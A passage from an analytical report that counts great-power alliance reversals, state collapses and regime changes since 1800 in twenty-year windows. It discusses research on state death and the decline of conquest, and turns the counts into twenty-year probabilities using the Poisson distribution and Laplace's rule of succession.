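Leeds and Savun found that democracies were 55 percent less likely to violate their alliances, and that alliances between a major and a minor power were 59 percent less likely to end in violation. Covering trade or other nonmilitary matters in the treaty cut the risk by 62 percent. They were surprised to find that requiring military coordination in peacetime roughly doubled it. They suggest that ambitious partners may fall out over the details very early, as Syria and Libya did after agreeing in 1980 to integrate their armed forces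 completely.

### What counts as a reversal

A reversal is a switch between hostility and friendship in the relationship between two states. The strict count includes a case only if the two states' forces fought each other and, within twenty years before or after, fought on the same side or had an alliance that promised military help. Both states must also have been great powers during the earlier relationship. The broad count adds cases in which only one state was a great power, the friendship was looser, or the hostility stopped short of fighting. Each case is counted in the window in which the new relationship began.

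The Napoleonic Wars clearly included alliance reversals. Prussia and Austria both signed alliances with Napoleon in 1812 and sent troops on his invasion of Russia. Prussia declared war on him in March 1813, and Austria followed in August. Both had been reluctant allies, since Napoleon had beaten them, but their changes of side still count as reversals. France's return to favor also belongs to this window, because the victors readmitted it to their councils in 1818, nine years before French, British and Russian ships fought together against the Ottoman fleet.

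The next window, 1820–1839, contains no such reversal between great powers. Russia and the Ottoman Empire fought a war in 1828–1829 and signed a defensive alliance in 1833, but this reversal goes in the broad count because the Ottomans are not on the list of great powers.

The Crimean War disrupted the alliances of 1815. Russia had sent an army to save the Austrian emperor from a Hungarian revolt in 1849, but in 1854 Austria signed an alliance with Russia's enemies, Britain and France. Austria never fought Russia, so this switch fails the strict test. France and Austria went to war in 1859, less than five years after signing the alliance, so that reversal passes. It is one of the weaker strict cases, because the alliance was halfhearted and Austria never joined the fighting against Russia.

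Relations between Austria and Prussia reversed twice in fifteen years. They fought Denmark as allies in 1864 and fought each other in 1866, and Austria-Hungary allied with Prussian-led Germany in 1879. Italy fought on Prussia's side in 1866, then joined Austria-Hungary and Germany in the Triple Alliance of 1882.

Britain's agreements with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907 are the best-known doubtful cases. Neither promised military help, and Britain had not fought France since 1815 or Russia since 1856, so only the broad version includes them. That seems perverse, since they probably shaped the century more than most of the switches that qualify under the narrower version. The twenty-year window would contain a reversal even without them, because Russia and Japan fought a major war in 1904–1905 and signed an alliance in 1916.

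Italy clearly reversed its alliance in 1915, though scholars can argue about whether it had already broken its promise by staying neutral in 1914. Its alliance with Germany and Austria-Hungary was defensive, and Italy justified its neutrality on the grounds that Austria had started the war. Italy switched sides again in 1943. The king dismissed Mussolini in July, the new government signed an armistice in September, and Italy declared war on Germany in October.

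The Soviet Union and Germany are harder to classify. In their pact of August 1939 they promised nonaggression and neutrality, and a secret protocol divided eastern Europe between them. Leeds and Savun leave pure nonaggression pacts out of their sample because such pacts require no active coordination. But both armies invaded Poland that September, so the two states were partners in practice. They had not fought openly since 1918, just over twenty years earlier, though Soviet and German crews had fought each other in the Spanish Civil War. The 1939 pact therefore counts as a reversal only under a broad definition, while the German invasion of June 1941 also meets a strict one.

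(France's treaty of mutual assistance with the Soviet Union in 1935 is another near miss. French troops had clashed with Bolshevik forces around Odessa in 1919, but this was a minor intervention in a civil war, at a time when Russia had dropped off the Correlates of War list of major powers.)

After 1945 the United States turned its two main wartime enemies into allies. It signed a security treaty with Japan in 1951, and West Germany joined NATO in 1955. Both count as great-power reversals because Germany and Japan were great powers during the war. But these switches followed total defeat and occupation, and neither country could have chosen freely.

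In the same years the wartime partnership between the Americans and the Soviets collapsed. This may be the most consequential reversal of the twentieth century, but it fails the strict test because the two never fought each other openly, which is a flaw in the test. Leaving it out doesn't change the number of windows with a qualifying reversal, since 1940–1959 has several other cases that pass, but it does make the test an unreliable guide to how often the two strongest states fall out.

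The Sino-Soviet split qualifies as a reversal because of the border fighting of 1969, provided that China was a great power at the time. Waltz's two-power list excludes China, which would move the case to the broad count. The American opening to China is doubtful because the two countries never promised to defend each other. They had fought in Korea until 1953, and they cooperated against the Soviet Union after Henry Kissinger's secret trip in 1971 and President Nixon's visit in 1972.

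Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999, and Bulgaria, Romania and Slovakia followed in 2004. All six had been part of the Warsaw Pact, but none was a great power and none had fought the United States in that period. Their changes of side count only in the broad version, and they are hardly independent of the Soviet collapse of 1991, which had already changed the polarity of the system. Georgia, which went from ally to enemy, is a better case for the 2000–2019 window. It belonged to a Russian-led collective security treaty until 1999 and was at war with Russia in 2008.

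### American alliances and the China-Russia partnership in late 2026

In April 2026 President Trump told reporters that he was "absolutely" considering taking the United States out of NATO, but he did not announce a withdrawal, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary. Will It Be Its Last?* (2026). He complained that the allies had not helped reopen the Strait of Hormuz, the oil route that the war with Iran had disrupted.

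Liana Fix's *In Ankara, Europe Faces an Accelerating U.S. Decoupling From NATO*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations at the end of June, described an American pullback from European security that the quarrel over Iran had sped up. The mood has since improved, at least in public. Taussig's *NATO 3.0* (2026) counts collective defense and higher funding among the important results of the Ankara summit, and argues that a stronger Europe will still need American leadership. Trump met NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, at Mar-a-Lago on November 25, and NATO's *Joint statement* (2026) calls the meeting "outstanding".

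None of this is a reversal. If the United States left NATO, that would be a very big cancellation, but it would not by itself make Europe an adversary. An American attempt to take Greenland by force would be different, since Greenland belongs to Denmark, a NATO member. The Strategist's *Australia and Japan are stewards of a wavering order* lists the talk of annexing Greenland among the reasons allies doubt Washington, but talk alone doesn't meet the definition of a reversal.

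The historian Robert Kagan does not expect American policy to recover after Trump. In the Brookings podcast *Will China replace America on the world stage?* (Czin and Hass, 2026), he called the present policy "a sharp break" and said that anyone expecting a snapback in 2029 was "deluded", partly because both parties now have strong isolationist wings. He also expects Japan to arm itself and move to a plan B.

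The Congressional Research Service's *Japan's Evolving Defense Policy and the U.S.-Japan Alliance* reports growing Japanese concern about American reliability and a commitment to nearly double defense spending, to 2 percent of GDP, between 2023 and 2028. A country that spends more on defense may be strengthening an alliance or preparing to do without it, but other observers see little sign that Japan is preparing to do without this one. CSIS's *Deepening Strategic Alignment* describes day-to-day cooperation as relatively smooth. Liff (2026) notes in *The US-Japan Alliance under Trump 2.0* that Trump has repeatedly joined Japan's prime ministers in calling for a "new Golden Age" of the alliance. An article in The Strategist draws on research that found no general move toward hedging among America's core allies.

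In Asia, an American ally is more likely to stay in the alliance but refuse to follow American policy than to switch sides. Carnegie India (2025) argues that Japan can worry about China's behavior without adopting Washington's preferred strategy. Such a refusal would matter to American AI policy, which depends on allied control of parts of the chip supply, but a count of reversals would not include it.

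China and Russia are growing closer. *Russia and China's Grand Strategy* (Wishnick, 2026) finds notable progress in military cooperation since 2022 and some progress in economic ties, long the weaker part of the partnership. *China, Russia pioneer new major-country relations model* (Wang, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin agreed in May to extend the countries' 2001 friendship treaty.

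Whether China and Russia are allies depends on the definition. A Chinese scholar in *Всестороннее практическое сотрудничество Китая и России придает новый импульс добрососедству* (2026), a Russian-language article from China's state news agency, Xinhua, lists the rejection of an alliance among the lasting principles of their 2001 friendship treaty. But the treaty also commits the two countries to consult when either sees a threat to its security, and the ATOP definition of an alliance includes written promises to consult in a crisis. Either way, the two declared a strategic partnership in 1996, so the broad count places their switch from enemies to partners in 1980–1999. Their closer ties since then are not another reversal.

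### The count

| Window | Strict cases | Main cases added by the broad count |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1819 | Prussia and Austria turn on France (1813) | none needed |
| 1820–1839 | none | Russia and the Ottoman Empire (1833) |
| 1840–1859 | France and Austria (1859) | Austria and Russia (1854) |
| 1860–1879 | Austria and Prussia (1866), Austria and Germany (1879) | none needed |
| 1880–1899 | Italy and Austria-Hungary (1882) | none needed |
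| 1900–1919 | Italy and Austria-Hungary (1915), Russia and Japan (1916) | Britain with France (1904) and Russia (1907) |
| 1920–1939 | none | Soviet Union and Germany (1939) |
| 1940–1959 | Germany and the Soviet Union (1941), Italy and Germany (1943), United States with Japan (1951) and West Germany (1955) | United States and Soviet Union (late 1940s) |
| 1960–1979 | China and the Soviet Union (1969) | United States and China (1971–1972) |
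| 1980–1999 | none | China and Russia (1996), three Warsaw Pact states into NATO (1999) |
| 2000–2019 | none | Further Warsaw Pact states into NATO (2004), Russia and Georgia (2008) |

Three of the strict windows each depend on one arguable case. Austria's alliance with France in the 1850s had little substance, Italy and Austria-Hungary took sixteen years to go from war to alliance, and China counts as a great power in 1969 only on some lists. Without those three cases, the strict count would be 4 of 11. The broad count was almost certain to reach the maximum, because a great power has dozens of relationships and needs to switch only one of them in twenty years.

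Under the stated rules, 7 of the 11 windows (64 percent) had an alliance reversal on the strict count, and all 11 did on the broad count.

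## State collapse, state death and regime change among great powers

A count of great-power collapses should include Austria-Hungary in 1918, which broke up, but not Germany in the same year, where most civil servants kept their jobs after the emperor left. Most other famous cases are harder to classify.

### Eight hard cases

| Case | State death (independence lost) | State collapse (breakup or no central authority) | Regime collapse | Main cause |
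|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1870 | No | No | Yes | Defeat by Prussia |
| Russia, 1917 | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Strain of a war it was losing |
| Austria-Hungary, 1918 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Defeat |
| Germany, 1918 | No | No | Yes | Defeat |
| France, 1940 | Disputed | No | Yes | Defeat by Germany |
| Germany, 1945 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Defeat and occupation |
| Japan, 1945 | Disputed | No | Yes | Defeat and occupation |
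| Soviet Union, 1991 | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Internal breakdown |

Russia's collapse took several years. The tsar abdicated in March 1917 after bread riots and an army mutiny in Petrograd, and his successors then lost control of much of the country in a civil war. The geographer A. J. Christopher recounts in *State Failure in the Twentieth Century* that Ukraine, Georgia, Armenia and Azerbaijan had recognized governments of their own from 1918 until Soviet forces overthrew them. By 1922 all four were back under Moscow's control. Whether Russia died as a state during those years depends on the dataset. Wimmer and Min (2006), in *From Empire to Nation-State*, complain that researchers usually treat Tsarist Russia, the Soviet Union and today's Russian Federation as one continuous state. Under that convention, Russia counts as the same state throughout, even after the Soviet Union broke up in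 1991.

The Soviet Union clearly collapsed, since fifteen countries replaced it. The blog post *what's the difference?* quotes a book by the political scientist Tanisha Fazal that classes this as a voluntary dissolution, like Czechoslovakia's. The word "voluntary" is generous, because the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus agreed to end the union in December 1991 over the objections of its president, Mikhail Gorbachev. Nine months earlier, about three quarters of voters in the nine republics that took part in a referendum had backed a renewed union. Russia then took over the Soviet seat at the United Nations and most of the Soviet treaties, which is a reason to say that the state shrank rather than died.

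Germany and Japan also fared differently after their defeats in 1945. Germany had no government of its own after the Allies assumed supreme authority that June, and two new German states replaced the old one in 1949. In Japan the American occupiers kept the emperor and governed through the existing ministries, so central authority never broke down, but Japan had no independent foreign policy until 1952. France likewise kept a government after its defeat in 1940, and Marshal Pétain's regime at Vichy was nominally independent until German troops occupied its zone in November 1942.

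Six of the eight followed defeat in war. Russia is a partial seventh, because its armies had lost heavily and the war had wrecked its food supply, though no enemy was near Petrograd when the tsar fell. The Soviet Union is the only one that fell without having lost a major war. (It had withdrawn from Afghanistan in 1989, but that war was small by comparison with the others.)

Regimes fall much more often than states do. At least one great power's regime collapsed in 8 of the 11 windows; the exceptions were 1880–1899, 1960–1979 and 2000–2019. France changed its system of government in 1814, 1830, 1848, 1870, 1940 and 1958, among other years. It stayed on the list of great powers except in 1940–1945. A regime collapse can still lead to a reordering, as it did after German democracy fell in 1933.

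### Fazal's study of state death

Fazal did the first systematic study of why states die. *The Return of Conquest?* (2022) defines state death as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state, though her lists also include mergers and breakups. Her original study, *State Death in the International System* (2004), found that states caught between two rivals are the most likely to die, and that violent state death almost stopped after 1945.

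Knowt's *State Death in the International System*, a set of study notes on the article, gives 50 deaths among 202 states, the last in 1992, and 35 of the 50 were violent. By that count, about 17 percent of all states died violently, whereas Fazal's 2022 article gives about a quarter. The difference probably comes from the revised list of states in her 2007 book.

Any such total depends on what counts as a state. Before 1920, Correlates of War requires a population above 500,000 and diplomatic missions with both Britain and France, which excludes many African and Asian states that Europeans later conquered. *States and their International Relations Since 1816* (2020) uses broader criteria and finds 482 states between 1816 and 2016, up from 363 in the dataset's previous version.

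Fazal calls a state between two rivals a buffer state. Each rival would be content to leave the buffer alone if it could be sure the other would too. Neither can make a promise the other will believe, so each has a reason to seize it first. Austria, Prussia and Russia partitioned Poland in this way between 1772 and 1795, and Japan annexed Korea after wars with China and Russia.

She tested the argument by estimating each factor's effect on a state's yearly risk of death. By Knowt's figures, being a buffer state multiplied the risk of violent death by about 2.4 and the risk of any kind of death by about 3.1. After 1945, the risk of violent death was 94 percent lower than before. The pattern held when she excluded state deaths during the Second World War. Neither military power nor alliances made much difference, which doesn't fit well with theories that states survive by building up their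 strength.

Lemke (2025), in *How States Die*, also finds no relation between a state's strength and its death, using a wider definition that includes unrecognized governments in control of territory. Lemke counts a state as dead when an unrecognized rival replaces its government. Kristian Skrede Gleditsch of the University of Essex admires the new data but asks whether other kinds of regime change would then have to count too.

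### Why conquest declined after 1945

According to Knowt's summary, Fazal offered three possible reasons in 2004 for the fall in violent state deaths: the stability of the bipolar order, the rising cost of occupying a hostile country, and a norm against taking territory by force. She thought the cause was probably a combination of these. In her 2007 book, *State Death*, she puts more weight on the norm and on the United States as its enforcer, and warns that violent state death could become common again if American power or preferences shifted.

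Lemke tests the strong form of this claim in his chapter *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025). He finds that state death became less likely after 1945 only for unrecognized governments, which he calls territorial contenders. This is the opposite of what one would expect from a norm meant to protect sovereign states. He attributes the result to his sample, which covers only the developing world, and reports that the usual finding doesn't replicate without the developed world.

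Many of the sovereign states that died violently before 1945 were European, including the small German and Italian states and those conquered by Hitler and Stalin. If the fall in conquest depends on including Europe in the data, it could owe as much to nuclear weapons, American troops and the division of the continent as to any norm against conquest. But the developing world had few sovereign states before 1945, so Lemke had fewer deaths from which to detect a decline.

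Dan Altman, a political scientist at Georgia State University, doubts the norm for a different reason. Altman (2020), *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, uses a more thorough collection of conquest attempts than earlier research had and finds that attempts to take whole countries became much rarer, while seizures of small areas did not. Before 1945, a state that wanted territory often started a war and then occupied a large region. Now it more often grabs a small area with few people and no garrison, and gambles that the victim won't fight over it. If a norm against conquest explained the change, small seizures should have declined too. Altman concludes that conquest changed because states avoid starting wars, rather than the reverse. His book *Taking Territory*, which the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026) describes, makes the same case at length.

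Fazal can reply that her claim was always about the survival of whole states. Altman agrees with her about the facts of state survival but disagrees about the reason for it. Historians may also date the norm against conquest too late. *Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves* (Goettlich 2025) describes restraint about conquest among nineteenth-century empires, long before the norm supposedly began.

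Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 tested all of these accounts. Fazal wrote that spring that a puppet government in Kyiv would not break the norm against conquest, because Ukraine's borders would survive, and that the worst outcome would be Russia absorbing the whole country. But she also thought that a small violation quietly accepted might do more harm in the long run than a big one firmly rejected, and she suspected that the weak response to the seizure of Crimea in 2014 had encouraged Vladimir Putin. By March 2025 she was gloomier. In the opening of her next article, in RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025), she describes the norm as crumbling, calls the attempt to conquer an entire country an outlier, and warns that international recognition of Russia's gains would tempt others.

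Most of this debate concerns weak states next to strong ones. It has less to do with the United States or China, neither of which is in much danger of conquest. The norm against conquest may even have made internal breakdown more likely. Fazal cites Boaz Atzili's argument that rulers whose borders are safe have less need to build a working state, and gives Mobutu's Zaire as an example. In *Membership Has Its Privileges*, Fazal and Griffiths (2014) found that secessionist movements became significantly more common after 1945, partly because small states had become safer and better off.

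### Counting the great-power collapses

The strict count includes great powers that broke up into separate countries or had no government in control of most of their territory for at least a year. The broad count adds great powers that temporarily lost control of a large part of their territory. It also adds the Ottoman and Qing empires, which were vast but are missing from the usual lists of great powers after 1800.

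| Window | Strict count | Doubtful great-power cases | Ottoman and Qing empires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1819 | none | Spain (1808) | none |
| 1820–1839 | none | none | Ottoman Empire (1831–1833) |
| 1840–1859 | none | Austria (1848–1849) | Qing China (from 1851) |
| 1860–1879 | none | none | none |
| 1880–1899 | none | none | none |
| 1900–1919 | Russia (1917), Austria-Hungary (1918) | none | Qing China (1911–1912), Ottoman Empire (1918) |
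| 1920–1939 | none | none | none |
| 1940–1959 | Germany (1945) | none | none |
| 1960–1979 | none | none | none |
| 1980–1999 | Soviet Union (1991) | none | none |
| 2000–2019 | none | none | none |

The strict count is 3 of 11 windows (27 percent). Including the doubtful great-power cases raises it to 5 of 11 (45 percent), and including the two empires raises it to 6 of 11 (55 percent).

Some cases are borderline. Spain in 1808 barely qualifies, because it dropped off Jack Levy's list of great powers that same year. Napoleon forced the Spanish king and his heir to give up the throne, and local juntas took over much of the country. The Austrian emperor fled Vienna twice in 1848, and Hungary declared independence in 1849 before a Russian army helped put down the revolt. In China in 1967–1968, Red Guard factions toppled provincial governments and the army had to take over, but the table leaves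 this case out because Mao remained in charge.

Adding only the final falls of the Ottoman and Qing empires does not change the number of windows, because both happened in 1900–1919. Dating the Ottoman fall to 1922, when Turkey abolished the sultanate, would add 1920–1939 to the count. Counting the two empires' earlier crises does raise the total. The governor of Egypt rebelled in 1831 and beat the sultan's army so badly that the sultan turned to Russia for help, which led to the alliance of 1833. The Taiping rebels held Nanjing from 1853 to 1864, during a civil war that killed tens of millions of people.

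Like the Soviet Union, the Qing dynasty was not losing a major war when it fell. A revolt that began in one garrison in October 1911 spread through the southern provinces, and the last emperor abdicated four months later. Christopher notes that all the Chinese factions regarded the breakup that followed as temporary, and it was, though it lasted for decades.

For an agreement between two named countries, the risk per country is more useful than a count of windows. Counting each great power once for every window in which it appears on the list, even for part of it, gives 72 "great-power windows" since 1800. Four of them, or about 6 percent, contain a strict collapse. Including the two empires and all the doubtful cases gives 10 out of 84, or about 12 percent. These figures rest on very few events, and two of them, Russia in 1917 and Austria-Hungary in 1918, came out of the same war.

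### Why other states die at a different rate

Fazal estimates that a state disappeared every three years on average between 1816 and 1945. There were roughly 65 states then, about a third as many as now, so the rate was about 10 percent per state in twenty years. It fell steeply after 1945. Christopher lists 28 states that disappeared in the twentieth century, 11 in each of the first two quarters and only 6 in the second half, when there were between about 75 and 190 states. The rate for the second half was around 2 percent per state in twenty years, or 3 percent with the breakups of the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia, which Christopher leaves out.

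No great power appears on Christopher's list, which consists of states like Korea, Estonia and Zanzibar that larger neighbors absorbed or merged with. Great powers usually did the absorbing, and were vulnerable mostly to each other, in the two world wars, and to breakdown at home. So a change that protects small states, such as fewer wars of conquest, can sharply cut the general rate while barely changing the great-power rate. Since 1960 there has been one strict collapse in 19 great-power windows, about 5 percent, which is close to the figure for the whole period. A single case can't establish that the rate has held steady, but it doesn't support the idea that great powers have become as safe as other states.

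State failure is far more common than either collapse or death. The Political Instability Task Force, a group of researchers that the CIA has funded since 1994, counts revolutionary wars, ethnic wars, genocides and sudden collapses of democratic or central authority as state failure. By its count, a new episode has begun in roughly 2 percent of countries a year. If the risk were the same everywhere, about a third of countries would have an episode within twenty years, but the same poor and divided countries account for much of the total. The share of countries with some form of major political violence peaked at 29.9 percent in 1992, according to the Center for Systemic Peace's *Global Conflict Trends*. The Center also notes that secessions by force, voluntary breakups and mergers have been relatively rare since 1946, so few of these episodes changed borders.

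Rates of state failure are a poor guide to how often great powers collapse, because they count episodes that a state can survive. Barbara Harff's list of genocides and political mass killings, one of the State Failure Task Force's sources, includes China from 1966 to 1975. During those years the Chinese state held together, fought the Soviet Union on the Ussuri River, and hosted President Nixon.

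### Whether states grow weaker with age

In 2011 the complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman found that the lifespans of 41 ancient empires fit an exponential distribution, with an average of about 220 years. Under that distribution, an empire that has lasted three centuries is no more likely to fall next year than one that has lasted thirty years. If modern states follow the same pattern, the ages of the United States and the People's Republic do not shift these rates. At that average, the chance of falling in any given twenty years is about 9 percent, which is within the range of the great-power counts.

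In 2023, the ecologist Marten Scheffer and his colleagues reached a different answer using hundreds of premodern states, compared with Arbesman's 41. They found that the risk of a state's ending rose steeply over its first two centuries and then leveled off. They suggest several possible mechanisms, including environmental damage, growing inequality and institutions that exist to enrich an elite. Their evidence is stronger, because a sample as small as Arbesman's could easily miss such a rise. The implications for modern states, which have censuses, central banks and vaccines, are less clear.

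Christopher's figures seem to show the reverse, that states are most at risk when young, but they can't establish this because Christopher doesn't divide the deaths by the number of states of each age. Ten of the 28 lost their independence within ten years of gaining it, another ten within 25 years, and only three had been continuously independent for more than 50 years. But most countries in the twentieth century were young, so one would expect many of the states that died to be young as well.

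The ages of the two leading powers are also unclear. The United States dates from 1776, which would put it past Scheffer's two centuries of rising risk and on the plateau. China is 77 years old if counted from the founding of the People's Republic in 1949, and would then have more than a century of rising risk ahead of it. Counting from the first emperor in 221 BC makes the comparison invalid, because the Chinese state has ended and re-formed many times.

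### Communist Party rule in China and democracy in the United States

Modern regimes are better documented than ancient empires. Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz classified autocracies since 1946 by whether a party, an army, a royal family or one man held power. Dominant-party regimes lasted about 25 years on average, personal dictatorships roughly a decade, and military regimes less than that. If every party regime faced the same risk of ending each year, that average would give the Chinese Communist Party a slightly better than even chance of losing power within any twenty-year period.

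That is almost certainly too high, because fragile party regimes fall early and lower the average. The Chinese party has governed for 77 years, longer than the Soviet Communist Party (74) or Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party (71). Hardly any other party regimes have lasted past seventy years. Those in North Korea and Vietnam are still in power, while the Soviet and Mexican ones fell soon after reaching that age. Five cases are too few to show whether party regimes become more fragile with age.

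Xi Jinping's concentration of power is the main reason to raise the estimate. Xi abolished the presidential term limit in 2018, and Geddes and her colleagues found that regimes built around one man end sooner and are more likely to end violently. But Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that when a dictator died in office, the regime survived in about nine cases out of ten. China's regime survived Mao's death in 1976, although his allies in the Gang of Four were in prison within a month.

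Mexico's ruling party lost an election in 2000 and handed over a working state, whereas the Soviet state collapsed along with its ruling party. The Soviet Union was a federation of republics with a legal right to secede, and Russians were only about half its population. China's constitution includes no such right, and Han Chinese make up more than 90 percent of its people. For these reasons, the fall of China's Communist Party would be less likely to break up the country.

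For the United States the comparable risk is the breakdown of democracy. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found in 1997 that no democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975, and the United States is several times richer than that. Turkey has since become an exception on most measures. In 2023 Daniel Treisman, who also accounted for how long a country had been democratic, still estimated that the risk for a democracy like the United States was extremely low.

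Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way disagree with Treisman, arguing in Foreign Affairs in early 2025 that American democracy would probably break down during Trump's second term. They expected elections to continue but the government to use the state against its opponents. They and Treisman partly measure different things, since such a system could pass some tests of democracy and fail others. It would also leave the American state intact.

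The United States has come close to state collapse once, in 1861, when eleven states seceded and it took four years of war to bring them back. The table leaves this out because the United States became a great power only in 1899. Including it would add the 1860–1879 window to the broad total, raising it to 7 of 11.

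## From historical counts to a twenty-year probability

On the strict counts, three of the eleven windows since 1800 had no great-power reordering, five had one kind, two had two kinds, and only 1940–1959 had all three (a hegemonic shift, an alliance reversal and a state collapse). On the broad counts, every window had at least one kind. Four had one, three had two, and four had all three.

In the table, "strict" marks a window with at least one clear case, and "broad" marks a window with only doubtful ones.

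| Window | Hegemonic shift | Alliance reversal | State collapse | Kinds, strict | Kinds, broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1819 | broad | strict | broad | 1 | 3 |
| 1820–1839 | none | broad | broad | 0 | 2 |
| 1840–1859 | none | strict | broad | 1 | 2 |
| 1860–1879 | none | strict | none | 1 | 1 |
| 1880–1899 | none | strict | none | 1 | 1 |
| 1900–1919 | broad | strict | strict | 2 | 3 |
| 1920–1939 | none | broad | none | 0 | 1 |
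| 1940–1959 | strict | strict | strict | 3 | 3 |
| 1960–1979 | none | strict | none | 1 | 1 |
| 1980–1999 | strict | broad | strict | 2 | 3 |
| 2000–2019 | broad | broad | none | 0 | 2 |

Even on the strict counts, some kind of reordering happened in 8 of 11 windows, or 73 percent. But five of those eight windows contain only alliance reversals, which weakens the case for planning around upheaval. The Austro-Prussian War of 1866, for example, settled who would run Germany but left the number of great powers unchanged. An agreement between the two strongest states is more exposed to a hegemonic shift or a collapse than to an alliance reversal. Those occurred in only three windows (1900–1919, 1940–1959 and 1980–1999), or 27 percent.

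The count for 1920–1939 is zero, even though Hitler came to power and the Second World War began in that window. The clear reorderings that came out of the war, starting with Germany's attack on the Soviet Union, all happened after 1939, so they fall in the next window. Fixed windows will sometimes separate events from their consequences like this, and the obvious check is to shift the windows and recount.

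### Moving the boundaries and the definitions

Starting ten years later gives ten full windows, from 1810–1829 to 1990–2009. This leaves out the decade at each end, so it omits Napoleon's removal of the Spanish king in 1808.

| Kind of event | Strict, from 1800 | Strict, from 1810 | Broad, from 1800 | Broad, from 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hegemonic shift | 2 of 11 (18%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 5 of 11 (45%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
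| Alliance reversal | 7 of 11 (64%) | 6 of 10 (60%) | 11 of 11 (100%) | 10 of 10 (100%) |
| State collapse | 3 of 11 (27%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 6 of 11 (55%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Hegemonic shift or collapse | 3 of 11 (27%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 7 of 11 (64%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Any of the three | 8 of 11 (73%) | 7 of 10 (70%) | 11 of 11 (100%) | 10 of 10 (100%) |

Moving the date boundaries changes the rates by at most about six percentage points, while switching from strict to broad definitions changes them by 20 to 40 points. The definitions are therefore more worth disputing than the dates.

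The individual windows are less steady than the totals. On the shifted grid, the quiet ones are 1830–1849, 1890–1909 and 1970–1989, which ends in the year the Berlin Wall fell. Some windows also depend on a single event. The only strict case in 1880–1899 is Italy's alliance treaty with Austria-Hungary, which Lumen Learning's *Events of World War I* dates to May 20, 1882. Germany and Austria-Hungary had already allied in 1879, and if Italy had joined them then, the 1880–1899 window would have no strict case.

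The strict rule also has a loophole. Russian and Japanese troops served in the same eight-country expedition against the Boxers in China in 1900, and the two countries went to war in 1904. Read literally, the rule makes that a reversal between two great powers, which would fill the 1890–1909 window and raise the shifted total to 8 of 10. The table leaves it out because calling a joint expedition a friendship is a stretch.

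### From a yearly chance to a twenty-year one

The share of past twenty-year windows in which the great-power order changed is already a rough probability. Checking it, or converting a yearly rate into a twenty-year probability, requires the formula for cumulative risk.

Suppose an event has a chance p of happening in any given year. The chance that it doesn't happen that year is 1 − p. For it to stay away for T years, it has to stay away in every one of them, and the chance of that is 1 − p multiplied by itself T times. Whatever is left over is the chance of at least one event:

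1 − (1 − p)^T

In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues give the example of a 1 percent chance of nuclear war each year, which compounds to 63.4 percent over a century. Adding the yearly chances would give 100 percent, and averaging them would give 1 percent. The usual mistake is to guess too low, because people tend to underestimate how fast risk builds up.

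All the strict hegemonic shifts and collapses came out of three crises, around 1917–1918, 1945 and 1991. Three crises in 220 years is a rate of about 1.4 percent a year. At that rate, the probability of twenty years without a crisis is (1 − 3/220)^20, or 76 percent, which leaves a 24 percent chance of at least one.

The Poisson distribution gives the same answer. It describes how many events to expect when they arrive independently at a constant average rate. Here the average is 3 × 20/220, or 0.27 crises per window, so the chance of seeing none is e^(−0.27), or 76 percent.

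This is lower than the 27 percent from counting windows because a Poisson process sometimes puts two events into the same window, so three events fill slightly fewer than three windows on average. The three crises happened to fall in three different windows.

Both calculations assume that every year carries the same risk, which nuclear weapons, among other things, give reason to doubt.

### Laplace's rule and its starting assumption

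Laplace's rule of succession goes straight from the windows to a forecast. If an event happened in k out of n trials, the rule puts the chance that it happens in the next trial at

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession adds two imaginary windows to the record, one with the event and one without. With the event in 3 of 11 windows, it gives a probability of 4/13, or 31 percent. Its main merit is that it never gives 0 or 100 percent, and eleven observations are too few to justify either.

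What counts as a trial is less clear when the evidence is a stretch of time. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, illustrate this with two imaginary seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a two-thirds chance of another quiet decade. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52 percent. Dividing the decade into more trials moves the answer closer to one half, although the evidence is the same.

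Their replacement doesn't depend on the slicing. After S events in a fixed period of T years, the chance of no event in the next t years is

(1 + t/T)^−(S + 1)

For three crises in 220 years, the chance of no crisis in the next twenty is (1 + 20/220)^−4, or 71 percent, so the chance of at least one is 29 percent. Laplace's original rule gives 31 percent with twenty-year trials and 29 percent with yearly ones, so the choice of trial length hardly matters here. It matters much more when there are few or no past events, as with the earthquakes.

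The starting assumption makes more difference. Laplace's rule gives an event a 50 percent chance before any evidence. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this typically overestimates the probability of events that have never happened, and recommends taking a lower starting probability from comparable cases or common sense. Great-power crises have happened before, but with only eleven windows the starting probability still affects the result. Someone who starts from 10 percent, by adding one imaginary window with a crisis and nine without, gets 4/21, or 19 percent.

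### How much eleven windows can establish

The estimates so far run from 19 to 31 percent, but with so little data the uncertainty is much wider than that range. An exact 95 percent interval for 3 eventful windows in 11 runs from about 6 to 61 percent. There would be a one-in-forty chance of seeing three or more eventful windows if the true rate were 6 percent per window, and the same chance of seeing three or fewer if it were 61 percent.

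| Kind of event (strict count) | Windows | Share | Laplace's rule | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change of leading state | 1 of 11 | 9% | 15% | under 1% to 41% |
| Hegemonic shift | 2 of 11 | 18% | 23% | 2% to 52% |
| State collapse | 3 of 11 | 27% | 31% | 6% to 61% |
| Hegemonic shift or collapse | 3 of 11 | 27% | 31% | 6% to 61% |
| Alliance reversal | 7 of 11 | 64% | 62% | 31% to 89% |
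| Any of the three | 8 of 11 | 73% | 69% | 39% to 94% |

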